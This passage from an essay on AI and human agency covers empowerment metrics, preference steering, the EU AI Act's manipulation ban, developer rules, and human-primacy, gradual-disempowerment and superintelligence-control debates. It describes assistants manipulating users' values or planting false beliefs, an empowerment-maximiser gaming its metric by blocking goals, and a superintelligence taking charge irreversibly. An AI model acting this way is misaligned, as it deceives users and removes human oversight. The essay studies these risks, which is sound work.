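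*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) proves that, over a long enough horizon, raising empowerment also raises a lower bound on how well people achieve their own goals. The proof assumes that their possible goals are spread evenly over everything that could happen. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the idea to coding assistants, which often start with useful suggestions but then write functions the programmer did not want. In a user study, programmers preferred an assistant trained for empowerment to a baseline.

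People care about some outcomes more than others. They care whether a room is clean, but not where each speck of dust lies, and plain empowerment counts influence over both. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, give an example with four possible goals and three steps. One assistant blocks all four goals and gives the person seven useless switches. The person can flip one switch or none at each step, which gives eight choices per step and $3 \times \log_2 8 = 9$ bits of empowerment in total. The other assistant disables the switches and lets the person reach one of the four goals at any of the three steps, or none at all. That makes 13 possible histories and only 3.70 bits, so an AI that maximised empowerment would block the goals and provide the switches.

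Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, therefore bring goals back in without asking which ones a person has. For each possible goal $g$, they estimate $C_g$, which is roughly the probability that the person would reach the goal if they pursued it, with a discount for delay. The person's power is

$$I = \log_2 \sum_g C_g^{\,\zeta}.$$

They suggest setting $\zeta$ to 2, which favours goals the person can reach reliably. Ignoring delay, four goals the person is certain to reach give 2 bits, but four goals with an even chance of success give $\log_2(4 \times 0.25) = 0$ bits. An AI that maximised this measure would sometimes ask for confirmation before acting, and would avoid offering so many options that people made more mistakes.

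Neither measure captures whose wants a person is acting on. If someone replaces Ana's love of nursing with a love of selling insurance and she can still reach the same four outcomes, her score is 2 bits both before and after. Heitzig and Potham's measure has the same gap as the classical compatibilist test that Danielle passed. It would count getting the blond puppy as within her power, because she could get it if she pursued it, even though she is unable to want it.

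Counting every possible goal equally also has an advantage. The system gains nothing by moving Ana from one goal to another, whereas a system that maximises satisfaction can gain by making her easier to please. Everitt, Hammond and colleagues suggest that empowering people may require less complete alignment than satisfying their preferences directly. Empowerment therefore weakens one incentive for steering, but it doesn't rule out steering for another reason or as a side effect.

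Researchers often train assistants on a simpler measure called effective empowerment, which is how much information people's actions actually carry into the future, rather than the most they could carry. A person who has one settled goal and always takes the same route to it can score zero, because her actions never vary. An assistant that maximised this measure might therefore score higher with someone who couldn't make up her mind.

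Helping one person can also disempower someone else. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) give the example of a scheduling assistant that keeps booking scarce meeting rooms for a manager, so the rest of the team can't find one. They also simulated grids in which an assistant trained to empower one user moved boxes while a bystander pursued their own goals. In 27% to 96% of the layouts, depending on the conditions, the bystander had less influence than if the assistant had acted at random.

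Heitzig and Potham combine everyone's power in a formula that gives most weight to the least powerful. With one moderate setting, if four people each start with one bit of choice, no gain in power for three of them can make up for taking away the fourth person's only bit. But Heitzig and Potham also expect that their AI might give people false beliefs about one another if this helped them coordinate and reach their goals. An AI can therefore increase someone's power, as the formula measures it, by manipulating them. They suggest a penalty to discourage such lies.

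Other attempts to define human agency also face the problem of replaced wants. Under Abram Demski's "Vingean agency", something is an agent if we can predict the result of its behaviour better than the steps that lead there. Byrnes points out that a man brainwashed into wanting as many paperclips as possible would qualify, as long as his plans were clever enough. Jacob Cannell expects that AI systems will have to solve this problem anyway, since their own goals could be tampered with. Byrnes doubts that the solution would apply to people, because an AI that wants paperclips protects that goal, while people are still finding out what they want and care how they find out.

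### Following people's preferences about change

None of the designs above accounts for how people would like their preferences to change. Ashton and Franklin suggest that a system could ask for consent to such changes and also show users what it has inferred about them. If it infers from a month of viewing that someone loves 1970s musicals, she can reply that the viewing was a guilty pleasure or a mistake, and the system can treat it as an exception. Showing users these inferences takes little effort and gives them some evidence about themselves that does not depend on how they feel.

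*Constructive Alignment* turns preferences of this kind into limits on what an AI may do while it tries to improve someone's life. One limit is on inner conflict. The system estimates how far a person's short-term wants, practical goals, long-term commitments and values recommend different actions, adds this up over time, and must keep the total below a threshold. For example, an assistant that helped a man earn more for his family by working every evening could breach the limit. Another limit concerns regret. If $\theta_T$ stands for the person's preferences at the end of the period and $D$ for how dissatisfied they then are with the whole course of events $\tau$, the system must ensure that

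$$D(\tau; \theta_T) \leq \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the most regret the designers will tolerate.

Both limits allow thorough steering. The Ana whose tutor formed all her values might have no inner conflict, and she would look back on her life with approval because she would judge it by her final preferences. An AI could also reduce conflict by removing whichever commitment was in the way. Preventing this kind of steering would depend mostly on the further limits the framework calls for, on manipulation and on distorting people's beliefs. Requiring consent wouldn't prevent it either if a system had first changed what people will consent to.

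A variation is to judge changes in a person's wants by the preferences about change they had before using the AI. This would catch most steering that began in adulthood, but it would also bind people to opinions they had outgrown. Someone who once refused to hear arguments against her religion might now want to hear them. Asking her again at intervals and keeping her old answers where she can see them would at least let her notice the change, though it would not help her decide which answer to trust.

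### Assistants that ask questions

Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, starts from a dilemma people face because modern life presents them with more choices than they can handle. They may lose agency, the ability to pursue their goals effectively, if they refuse AI help, but accepting it may weaken their autonomy. Koralus uses the phrase "autocomplete for life" for this second outcome, in which the priorities that guide people's lives come less and less from themselves.

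One popular response is nudging, such as enrolling employees in a pension plan unless they opt out. Koralus thinks the usual defence, that nudges are inevitable, stretches the word "nudge". Every city has a layout, but that doesn't make urban planning inevitable, since many old cities grew up without a planner. He adds that people often choose much the same way however the options are worded, and that some researchers find no evidence that nudging works once they correct for the tendency to publish only positive results. He is more worried that an AI framing everyone's choices according to one view of their welfare could stop people from learning through their own varied attempts and mistakes.

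Koralus would instead build assistants modelled on Socrates, who taught by asking questions. Such an assistant would keep a problem manageable and ask questions that help the user examine it, without steering the user toward an answer chosen in advance. Ana's assistant might ask what she would miss about the hospital, or what might make her regret moving.

Questions can also steer people. An assistant paid to recruit Ana could ask her every week what she would do with a higher salary and never ask about rents. Koralus accepts this in a January 2026 lecture published by Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI. He says no fixed sequence of questions distinguishes a philosopher from a sophist, who argues to win. In his view, the difference is whether the conversation aims at truth. He then asks whether an AI needs significant autonomy of its own to aim at truth, which would mean that people can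 keep their autonomy only by giving some to machines.

It is hard to decide how much autonomy an assistant should have if people are to stay in charge. An assistant with no autonomy will ask whatever questions its owner wants, while one that pursues truth independently may be harder to correct. An intermediate possibility is to reward an assistant for helping people find considerations they had missed, whichever choice those support. This requires much less of the assistant than pursuing truth independently.

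Even with a neutral instruction, the chatbots in Rahman and colleagues' experiment temporarily shifted people's priorities. Developers therefore need to measure how a Socratic assistant affects people's values instead of relying on its style.

### The European ban on manipulation

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI since 2 February 2025. Since August 2025, authorities have been able to fine companies up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

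The main clause has several tests, and a system must meet all of them:

1. It uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. Its objective or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. This causes someone to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
4. The decision causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

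A second clause covers systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. In February 2025, the European Commission published non-binding guidelines that contrast manipulation with lawful persuasion, which is transparent and respects people's autonomy.

The words "or effect" allow the second test to cover a strategy that a system learned without anyone at the company planning it. According to an introductory passage in the Act, the company need not have intended the harm either. But the selective advice in Ana's case would probably escape the ban even if a court found it deceptive, because she ends up with a better-paid job in a city she can leave, which is hard to call significant harm. The Act protects people from being hurt by manipulation, and treats the loss of control over their own wants as part of the method rather than as a harm in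 itself. The ban also requires a distorted decision, so it would be hard to apply to a tutor that slowly changed what a child cared about.

It can be hard to prove that the third test is met. An authority with results like those of the e-book experiment could show that persuasion had changed many people's choices but still be unable to identify any one customer who would have chosen differently. People who complain will usually have even less evidence, unless the company keeps records and has to share them.

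### What developers ask of their own models

AI companies can forbid influence that does no obvious harm, because their rules don't have to hold up in court. Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026 and used in training, Claude should change people's beliefs only by legitimate means such as evidence and sound argument. Claude may appeal to emotion if the appeal is accurate and relevant. The constitution treats influence as a warning sign if Claude would not want to disclose it or the person would be upset to discover it. Claude should also encourage independent thinking and accept reliance that people would endorse on reflection. Businesses that build products on Claude may restrict what it does, but may not have it manipulate users against their own interests, for instance through false urgency.

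The warning sign closely resembles Christman's test of whether Ana would resist the influence if she knew about it. It would catch both selective advice and pressure. Like Christman's test, it can miss influence on a user whose values an AI has shaped for twenty years, since she may not be upset by anything she discovers.

OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave, said in its 2025 versions that an assistant must not steer users in pursuit of an agenda of its own, including by hiding relevant facts or using selective emphasis. Ana's selective adviser does almost exactly this, though the agenda may be an employer's. Whether the rules protect her in that case depends on what they let businesses tell the assistant to do.

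An assistant may not follow its written rules. HumanAgencyBench, a 2025 benchmark by Sturgeon, Samuelson, Haimes and Anthis, tests whether assistants support users' agency in six ways, including asking clarifying questions, leaving important decisions to the user and not trying to change the user's values. The assistants tested gave low to moderate support overall, and more capable models were not consistently better. Anthropic's models scored highest overall but lowest on leaving users' values alone.

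These results are for models that are now more than a year old. One of the tests is also open to dispute because it marks an assistant down for pressing a user to reconsider a stated value, which some people would call manipulation and others honest advice. The benchmark scores individual replies, so it can detect an assistant that argues with someone's values but would probably miss one that mentions the pay forty times in two years and never mentions the rents.

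## What it would cost to keep humans the main cause of what happens

Rules for AI assistants protect people within individual conversations. Every assistant in a country could avoid steering what its users want while other AI systems ran the banks, courts and army. The users would still form their own wants but have little influence over anything. Human primacy is the broader view that human choices, rather than those of machines, must remain the main cause of what happens in the world. How much people would have to give up for it depends on how strictly they interpret it.

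### Four versions of human primacy

Suppose a city is planning a heart hospital with the help of a very capable AI. The council picks the site, doctors pick the treatments, and the AI only supplies information. People make every important decision, so we can call this the decision version of human primacy.

In the aims version, people set the goals and machines carry them out. The council asks for as few deaths from heart disease as possible within a budget, and the AI picks the site, the staff and the treatments.

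The values version is about how people's wants change. The AI may run the whole hospital, but if the residents come to care more about prevention than about surgery over thirty years, the best explanation must be their own choices, such as what they read and whom they argued with, rather than what the AI did to them.

In the veto version, the AI may even choose the goals, as long as people can stop it.

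A city that follows the decision version will usually have a veto too, but neither guarantees the values version. The councillors could vote on every detail of what gets built after an assistant had spent ten years shaping their tastes. Only the values version directly rules out machines steering people's preferences, and it is the version that prominent supporters of human control say the least about.

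Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan monk who advises the Vatican on AI, comes closest to the decision version in *How the Catholic Church thinks about superintelligence*. He calls it morally unacceptable to over-delegate "critical decisions" to machines. He insists that only people should decide whether to take a life or deprive someone of liberty, whether in war, in court or in a hospital. He doesn't list the other critical decisions. He also leans towards the values version, because he warns against designs that erode autonomy and wants people to have a right to live free of AI.

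Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, holds a view similar to the aims version. In *Mustafa Suleyman warns against the creation of entirely unbounded, autonomous advanced AI* (2025), he proposes a "humanist superintelligence" that would far surpass people in particular fields, such as medicine, but "must forever remain unequivocally subordinate to humanity".

Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, also wants machines to remain tools, at least for now. He would stop the development of AI that combines high autonomy, broad generality and intelligence at or above the level of the best humans. He allows that humanity might one day build "more sovereign" systems that act like wise benefactors, and so give up its primacy, if it understood them well enough and made the decision together.

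On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the chief executive and president of OpenAI, described human control as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that they want AI companies to agree on a series of limits and to prove that their safeguards are adequate before passing each one. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. This is a kind of veto over building the next system, which is probably easier to use than a veto over a superintelligence that already exists.

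### Losing influence without a takeover

Aguirre argues for primacy on the grounds that nobody could understand or predict a superintelligence, so nobody could control it. Even if it treated people well, it would decide the future instead of them. Altman and Brockman partly agree. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026), they warn that even a perfectly aligned AI may be beyond human control if it is far beyond human understanding. People who think that power can make others unfree even when it isn't used have a further reason to agree.

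Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose their influence through many small changes in how the economy, the state and other social systems work, even without any hostile AI or single major breakthrough.

Suppose a bank lets an AI approve loans because it loses less money than the staff did. Its competitors have to do the same. Businesses then use AI to write applications that the banks' AI is more likely to approve, and the regulator, who can't keep up, buys an AI to check both. Each step is sensible, and nobody votes to remove people from lending. But twenty years later, a citizen who thinks the wrong people are getting loans can't find anyone who could change how they are approved.

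Institutions might also have less reason to listen to people. Governments have needed citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, and companies have needed them as workers. If machines could fill these roles, people would lose a kind of bargaining power that doesn't depend on anybody's goodwill.

If Kulveit and colleagues are right, a veto is less useful than it sounds. The citizens could stop the banks at any point, but there would never be an obvious moment to do it, and by the end the economy would depend on the system they wanted to stop.

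*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Recent events give the objection some support. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that Anthropic has put off training its next model by at least six weeks, and will wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones. But these delays are short and voluntary. A whole industry taking back decisions it had handed to AI would be much stronger evidence against gradual disempowerment.

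### Lives and wealth

About 170,000 people die every day, or about 62 million a year, according to Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). If a superintelligence would have cured what they die of, their deaths are among the consequences of not building it. For this reason, Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who has to decide whether and when to risk an operation, and he rejects the comparison of building superintelligence to playing Russian roulette.

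His simplest model counts only the life expectancy of people alive now. Without superintelligence, they have about 40 years left on average. With it, he assumes that medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If launching superintelligence has a probability $x$ of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

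$$(1 - x) \times 1400 > 40,$$

or when $x$ is below about 97%. The result changes a good deal if medicine achieves less, or if life also gets better.

| Life expectancy after a successful launch | Highest risk worth taking if life is as good as now | Highest risk worth taking if life is twice as good |
|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97% | 99% |
| 60 years | 33% | 67% |

The 97% is a break-even point for an average, not advice. At that level of risk, almost everyone would very probably die soon in exchange for a small chance of enormously long lives. The model also excludes future generations and everything people care about besides the length and quality of their own lives. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

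Few supporters of primacy want to wait forever, so Bostrom's timing model is more relevant to them. In it, safety research gradually reduces the risk of disaster while people keep dying of other causes. The best delay is usually less than ten years, unless the initial risk is very high and research is slow. Waiting makes little sense if research makes almost no progress, and a short wait is enough if research is very fast.

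A rough calculation shows why. A constant death rate of 2.5% a year gives a life expectancy of 40 years. Waiting another year is worthwhile only if it reduces the risk of disaster by more than about two percentage points. Otherwise, more people would die during the wait than the extra safety would save. Suppose the risk starts at 20%. If research halves it every year, the best wait is about two and a half years. If research removes a tenth of it every year, the best wait is only about eight months. If research removes a hundredth of it every year, launching at once is best.

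But 62 million deaths a year among roughly eight billion people is a death rate of less than 0.8%, not 2.5%. Most people alive today will die decades from now, so fewer would die during the next few years of waiting than a constant rate implies. With the actual rate, the best wait in the middle case rises from eight months to about a decade. Anyone using such a model to argue against a pause therefore needs to be careful about whose deaths it counts and when those deaths occur.

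The cost in money is even harder to estimate. Aguirre puts the world's annual output at about $100 trillion. If advanced AI would raise that by a tenth, each year of delay would cost $10 trillion, some of which would have gone to people who are now very poor.

These losses would be greatest under the decision version, because medical research involves many important decisions, and each would have to wait for a person. The aims version could keep most of the benefits if people could safely tell a machine to cure a disease and leave it to work. A veto over a running system would give up only the benefits of what people stop. Altman and Brockman propose a veto over building a system, which would delay everything that system would have done.

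### Slower and worse decisions

Suppose that in 1,000 patients with chest pain, the heart hospital's doctors would miss 50 heart attacks and its AI would miss 20. Under the decision version, if the doctors make every diagnosis, the hospital would miss 30 more heart attacks than if the AI made them.

A veto can also lead to deaths. Suppose the AI makes the diagnoses and the doctors overrule it 40 times. The doctors are right 15 times and wrong 25 times, so the hospital misses 30 heart attacks, ten more than if they had never overruled the AI. The veto would save lives if doctors used it only when they had relevant information the AI lacked, but they can't always tell when they do.

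Checking also takes time. If the AI made 10,000 decisions a day and a person spent five minutes on each, the hospital would need about a hundred people working eight-hour days to approve them. They would probably soon start approving everything without reading it, and the hospital would then be paying them even though the AI was in effect making the decisions alone.

Keeping the veto useful would also mean worse diagnoses for some patients. The doctors who got worse at detecting tumours after working with AI would have been less able to notice its mistakes. To stay in practice, doctors would have to diagnose some patients themselves, even though the AI would do it better.

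Benanti accepts worse decisions because he thinks handing grave decisions to a machine strips them of their moral weight. This is persuasive about a prison sentence, since a judge can answer for it to the person who has to serve it. But a defendant who knew that a machine convicted innocent people half as often as a human judge did might well prefer the machine. It seems odd to insist on a human judge for the sake of the defendant's dignity if the defendant would prefer the machine.

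### What the ants could not ask for

A less obvious drawback of the aims version is that people can only set aims they can think of. Conitzer's *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* illustrates this with stories in which ants, standing for us, have somehow made humans, standing for a superintelligence, serve them. The humans do what the ants want, as the ants understand it.

In the first story, the humans build bridges for the colonies and kill anteaters with spears. They do this very well and find it satisfying. Then ants start dying in large numbers. No ant ever wanted the humans to study disease, so the humans have no idea what to do and go on building bridges while the colonies collapse.

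Conitzer then relaxes the restrictions one at a time. If humans may study the world but may only give the ants information, they discover that a fungus is responsible but can't explain a fungus to an ant. If they may act, but only in ways that ants would recognise, they lead infected ants away from the colony. They still may not use an antifungal, and many colonies still collapse.

Letting the humans act freely does not solve the problem. In another story, they have learned to value the satisfaction of killing anteaters, so they breed anteaters on enormous farms and release them next to the colonies. The ants might hate this if they understood it, but they don't know what an anteater farm is, so they can't object to one and a veto would be useless to them.

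The humans might instead do what the ants would want if they understood everything that humans understand. In Conitzer's last story, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences decides that some ants should travel in spaceships at nearly the speed of light. Its members disagree about the method, and there is probably no right answer, since an ant that understood physics would be a very different creature. In practice the council decides what happens, even though it is meant to serve the ants' wants.

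The comparison to ants is a little unfair to us. An ant can't ask for protection from whatever is killing its colony, but people often make open-ended requests like this. A patient, for example, can ask for a cure without knowing any biochemistry. Conitzer also considers whether people could follow a superintelligence's reasoning with enough effort and help. He isn't confident they could, and notes that quantum physics already seems close to the limit of what people can grasp.

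Open-ended requests help only up to a point, because the less precisely people specify what they want, the more the machine decides. But if they specify more, they lose more of the help they could not have imagined. Conitzer accepts that people might reasonably settle for less than a superintelligence could do for them, as long as they admit what they are giving up.

### Who would enforce the limits

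A country could keep human judges whatever its neighbours did, but keeping human generals or stock traders would be much harder if its rivals used faster machines. OpenAI says its September pause came "at a real competitive cost", and it wants shared rules so that cautious companies do not fall behind.

Some campaigners want more than shared limits. ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* calls for a ban on developing superintelligence. According to Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue for a global ban that would also cover the computing infrastructure it would need and research into better algorithms. The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want* reports a milder proposal by Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, for an international body that could slow the most advanced work if necessary.

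Aguirre gives the most detailed plan. Governments would require companies to report how much computation they use, and would cap the amount that anyone could use to train or run an AI. Security features in the chips could help enforce the caps, which is practical because only a few companies make the specialised hardware. Developers of highly autonomous, general and intelligent AI would be strictly liable for any harm it did, while developers of safer tools would have some protection from lawsuits. Eventually, countries would need agreements like those that limit nuclear weapons. Altman and Brockman's statement is much vaguer. Constantin points out that it doesn't specify the first limit, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen if one didn't.

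The philosopher Toby Ord thinks the United States and China could eventually agree not to build superintelligence, according to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*. Today people have to extrapolate to see the danger, but nearer the threshold they could see it in what existing systems can do. This hope depends on gradual progress. Ord also expects that if AI began to improve itself rapidly, the first company to reach that point could gain a lead of many effective years. Governments would then be most tempted to break an agreement when keeping it mattered most.

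An agreement that worked would create a powerful enforcer. A body that could switch off a dangerous laboratory's chips could also switch off a newspaper's, and its members might be tempted to keep the best systems for themselves. Unless people could challenge the enforcer and remove its officials, they would escape domination by AI but be dominated by the enforcer instead. A ban on research into algorithms would be even harder to police without spying on researchers, because an algorithm fits on a few sheets of paper. This is a reason to prefer Aguirre's limits on large computing centres, which are easier to inspect without watching everybody.

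### Steering by other people

Human primacy restricts only machines, so it doesn't stop people from steering one another. C. S. Lewis described the extreme case in *The Abolition of Man*, which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses. Lewis claims that each new human power over nature is also a power of some people over others, and of earlier generations over later ones. If one generation learned to shape human character at will, a few hundred "conditioners" could decide what billions of later people would value, and therefore how those people would use their machines, however advanced.

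Lewis does not object to teaching children values. A Roman father who believes it is noble to die for one's country teaches his son what he thinks is a truth that binds them both. If he doesn't believe it but finds it useful for his son to, he is more like a poultry-keeper, who raises birds for purposes they know nothing about.

A world run by conditioners would satisfy every version of human primacy. People would make the important decisions, set the aims and hold the veto, and human choices would best explain why later generations valued what they did. Powerful AI tools would make the conditioners' work much easier. If an employer pays for an assistant to pressure Ana, the main cause of her move may well be human, but that doesn't make her situation any better.

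Carlsmith thinks Lewis is wrong that shaping later people's values must be tyranny. Suppose he can create either Alice, who wants only paperclips, or Bob, who loves joy. Whoever he creates will receive a machine that can make paperclips or joy. He creates Bob because he knows Bob will use it to make joy, and Bob does. Carlsmith holds that Bob is as free as anyone, because nobody forces him and he can think about the choice for as long as he likes. Creating Bob is also very different from breaking into Alice's house and altering her brain until she loves joy, because Bob had no earlier values to override.

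This is a hard-line compatibilist view of original design, with the same strengths and weaknesses as in the case of Ernie and the goddess. It helps least with children, who are neither new creations like Bob nor fully formed people like Alice. Carlsmith admits this, and he thinks adults are not fully formed either.

He therefore looks for rules about how to influence people. It matters whether they consent, understand what they are agreeing to, and can refuse. The method also matters. He is happy for others to try to change his moral views with thought experiments, but not by directly adjusting his brain. Even people who are glad to exist can live under a tyranny, as they would if a dictator filled the future with happy, loyal copies of himself.

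These rules apply equally whether a human or a machine is doing the influencing. If they are the right rules, then whether the cause is human should not be the main test. A supporter of human primacy could answer that we have some experience of limiting one another's power and almost none of limiting a superintelligence's. This is a good reason to watch machines more closely, but it does not make conditioning by humans acceptable.

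### Narrow tools, delay and authorship

One reply from supporters of primacy is that many of the benefits don't require a superintelligence that acts on its own. Aguirre expects "Tool AI" to transform medicine, science and education without combining high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence. If he is right, people could have many of the cures and keep control. Tools that reduced the death rate would also mean fewer people died while waiting for anything more powerful. But nobody knows how much of Bostrom's 1,400 years tools could deliver, and reversing ageing may be beyond them.

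A narrow AI tool can also steer what people want. An AI that works out the shapes of proteins doesn't persuade anyone, but Suleyman's examples of humanist superintelligence include companions that ease the mental load of daily life and teaching that adapts to each pupil. These are the kinds of product most able to steer people. A companion could remain entirely under its owners' control while changing what its users want.

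Another reply is that people can undo a delay but may be unable to undo a loss of self-determination. If humanity doesn't build a superintelligence now, it can still build one in 2050, but a superintelligence that had taken charge might never hand power back. This argument is strong when applied to humanity as a whole, but people who die in 2040 would never see the delay end. The delay might also outlast the danger, because the body enforcing it might be reluctant to dissolve itself.

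The argument supports a temporary limit better than a permanent one. Suleyman's "forever" would apply even if later systems had their own interests or turned out to be wiser than any human government. Some readers of Benanti's essay objected that he condemns such minds to servitude before anyone knows what they are. Aguirre's version avoids most of this problem because it lets people change their minds. Carlsmith likewise wants civilisation to become much wiser before it makes irreversible choices about its future.

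Finally, people may reasonably accept a worse result in order to have produced it themselves. Iris would rather earn her own fortune than have an AI top it up, and climbers don't usually want a lift to the summit. Altman and Pachocki write that a future in which machines did everything would be "unfulfilling".

We can use Bostrom's model to estimate how much people would have to value authorship to justify refusing superintelligence. Suppose superintelligence carries a 10% risk of killing everyone and would otherwise give people 1,400 years without authorship. Refusing it makes sense only if a year of such a life is worth less than about 3% of a year now. If it would give them only 60 years, the threshold rises to 74%, and many people might value a year without authorship at less than that. The argument from authorship is therefore reasonable if the benefits are moderate, but if they are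 as large as Bostrom hopes, it requires believing that life without authorship is worth very little.

Accepting losses to remain the author of one's own life is also easier to justify than imposing those losses on other people. In Bostrom's comparison, the patient decides about their own operation, but humanity isn't a single patient. A healthy 25-year-old who votes to wait twenty years for superintelligence risks little, while someone with a fatal illness would die during the wait. Benanti asks for clear public consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and Aguirre asks for a decision by humanity as a whole, but neither explains how to count the votes of people who would not live to see a later decision.

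### Whether "main cause" can be a goal

Human choices have never been the main cause of everything that happens. Earthquakes and epidemics have shaped history too. So human primacy must mean that human choices matter more than those of machines. This must apply only to important things, because software already makes far more small decisions, such as which advertisement to show, than people do each day.

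The formal test of a causal source measures how reliably and stably a result follows from each cause. It was hard enough to apply to one purchase of headphones, and it produces strange results for a civilisation. Suppose engineers in 2030 give a superintelligence a set of aims, and it pursues them past every obstacle for a hundred years. The engineers' decision would be a very stable cause of how people live in 2130. By this test, humans would be the main cause of what happens, although nobody alive at the time would have any say. That would satisfy Lewis's conditioners, but hardly anyone else who wants human primacy. The goal therefore has to be that the choices of living people, preferably most of them, are the main cause of what happens.

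An AI could also be the main cause of human primacy. A guardian AI might let people run everything and step in only when they were about to lose control to another machine. People would make their own daily decisions, but their ability to keep making them would depend more reliably on the guardian than on anything they did. This would satisfy someone who wanted primacy in order to make the decisions, but not someone who objected to living at a machine's discretion.

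Companies and governments would also need something to measure. According to Constantin, OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, which the company calls its closest approximation to a model's IQ. Even if perplexity tracked ability perfectly, it would not measure who was in control. For example, one country could use a model to inform its voters while another used a model with the same score to make decisions in their place.

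Testing for counterfactual dependence in one institution at a time would be more useful. We could check whether the heart hospital would change its plans if residents voted for prevention, and whether residents who rarely used the city's AI wanted the same things as those who used it daily. Neither check is perfect. For example, people who avoid AI may differ from daily users in other ways. But inspectors could carry out both checks without first working out what caused what in the world as a whole. If they found that the hospital would change its plans but the two groups wanted different things, they would know that residents still had power over the hospital but perhaps not over their own wants.
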